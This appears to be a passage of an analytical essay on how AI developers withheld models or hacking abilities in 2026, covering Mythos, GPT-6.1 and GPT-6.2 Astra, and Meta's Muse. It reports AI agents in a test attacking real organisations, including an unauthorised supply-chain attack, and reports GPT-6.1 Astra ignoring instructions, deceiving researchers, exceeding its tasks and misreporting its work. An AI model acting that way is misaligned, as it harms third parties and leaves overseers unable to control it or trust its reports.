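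AISI disclosed that during one of its routine hacking tests, AI agents had taken sustained action against real people and organisations, and in October it published an investigation into why Mythos 5 had pursued an unauthorised supply-chain attack. Outside testing is the best way anyone has to check a company's unsupported claims, but here it led to some of the behaviour that the restrictions were supposed to prevent. Such incidents also give developers a safety reason to limit even researchers' access, and outsiders will find it hard to distinguish that from a wish to avoid scrutiny.

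In *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied*, published on 29 September, Gangwar (2026) summarised a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. In internal tests, the model had ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and done things outside its assigned tasks. OpenAI confirmed that it had held the model back, saying it fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on telling users what work it had done.

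Hype is a poor explanation for this, since a company might boast that its model can hack anything, but hardly that the model lies to the company's staff. It is harder to tell whether OpenAI acted out of caution or ordinary quality control, because few businesses would pay for an assistant that opens their applications without permission. OpenAI gave up an expected improvement over its best model while competing closely with Anthropic, so the decision probably cost it some business, but it still had GPT-6 Astra to sell. The findings also came from OpenAI's own tests, so outsiders had less evidence to judge by than they had with Mythos Preview.

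Outside testers had even less to go on with Meta. Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). He mentioned the delay while suggesting that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, so it served as an example of a company restraining itself. His statement alone is not enough to tell whether the model was dangerous or merely late.

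### From withholding a model to withholding an ability

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, about seven weeks after the news that it had dropped GPT-6.1. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had used the time to strengthen its safeguards. It had also paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. The release came days before Anthropic was due to go public.

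The new model was at least as capable of harm as the ones before it. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 Astra and its cheaper companion, Sol, as Critical for hacking. It also rated Astra as High for its ability to speed up AI development, a first for one of its public models. Ordinary subscribers could use both models, although the Critical rating had seemed exceptional in September. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026) adds that OpenAI tightened its filters and warned that they might interfere with some legitimate security research.

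Anthropic had moved in the same direction by November, when it was offering Mythos 5.2 only to security teams and life scientists it had vetted, while anyone with a paid subscription could use Fable 5.2. The two are the same underlying model with different filters, and both cost developers $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* explains that in most Claude applications the company passes flagged questions about hacking to Opus 4.8 and those about biology to Opus 5.

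Anthropic's own test results suggest why withholding a whole model had become impractical. With its safeguards off, Opus 5.5, which Anthropic recommends for most everyday work, scored 67.6% on a test of hacking scenarios, compared with 61.7% for Mythos 5.1, a model that only vetted organisations could use. On a second test, rediscovering known software flaws, Opus 5.5 scored 81.3% to Mythos's 78.3%. Continuing to withhold every model as good at hacking as Mythos would soon have left Anthropic with no new models to sell.

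Seven months after the announcement of Glasswing, Anthropic was still keeping the full hacking ability of its best models from the public, long after OpenAI had caught up. This is some evidence of caution, because a company that cared only about keeping up with its rival could have relaxed the filters that annoyed its customers. But after June, Anthropic gave up far less by withholding that ability, since it could sell everything else the model did.
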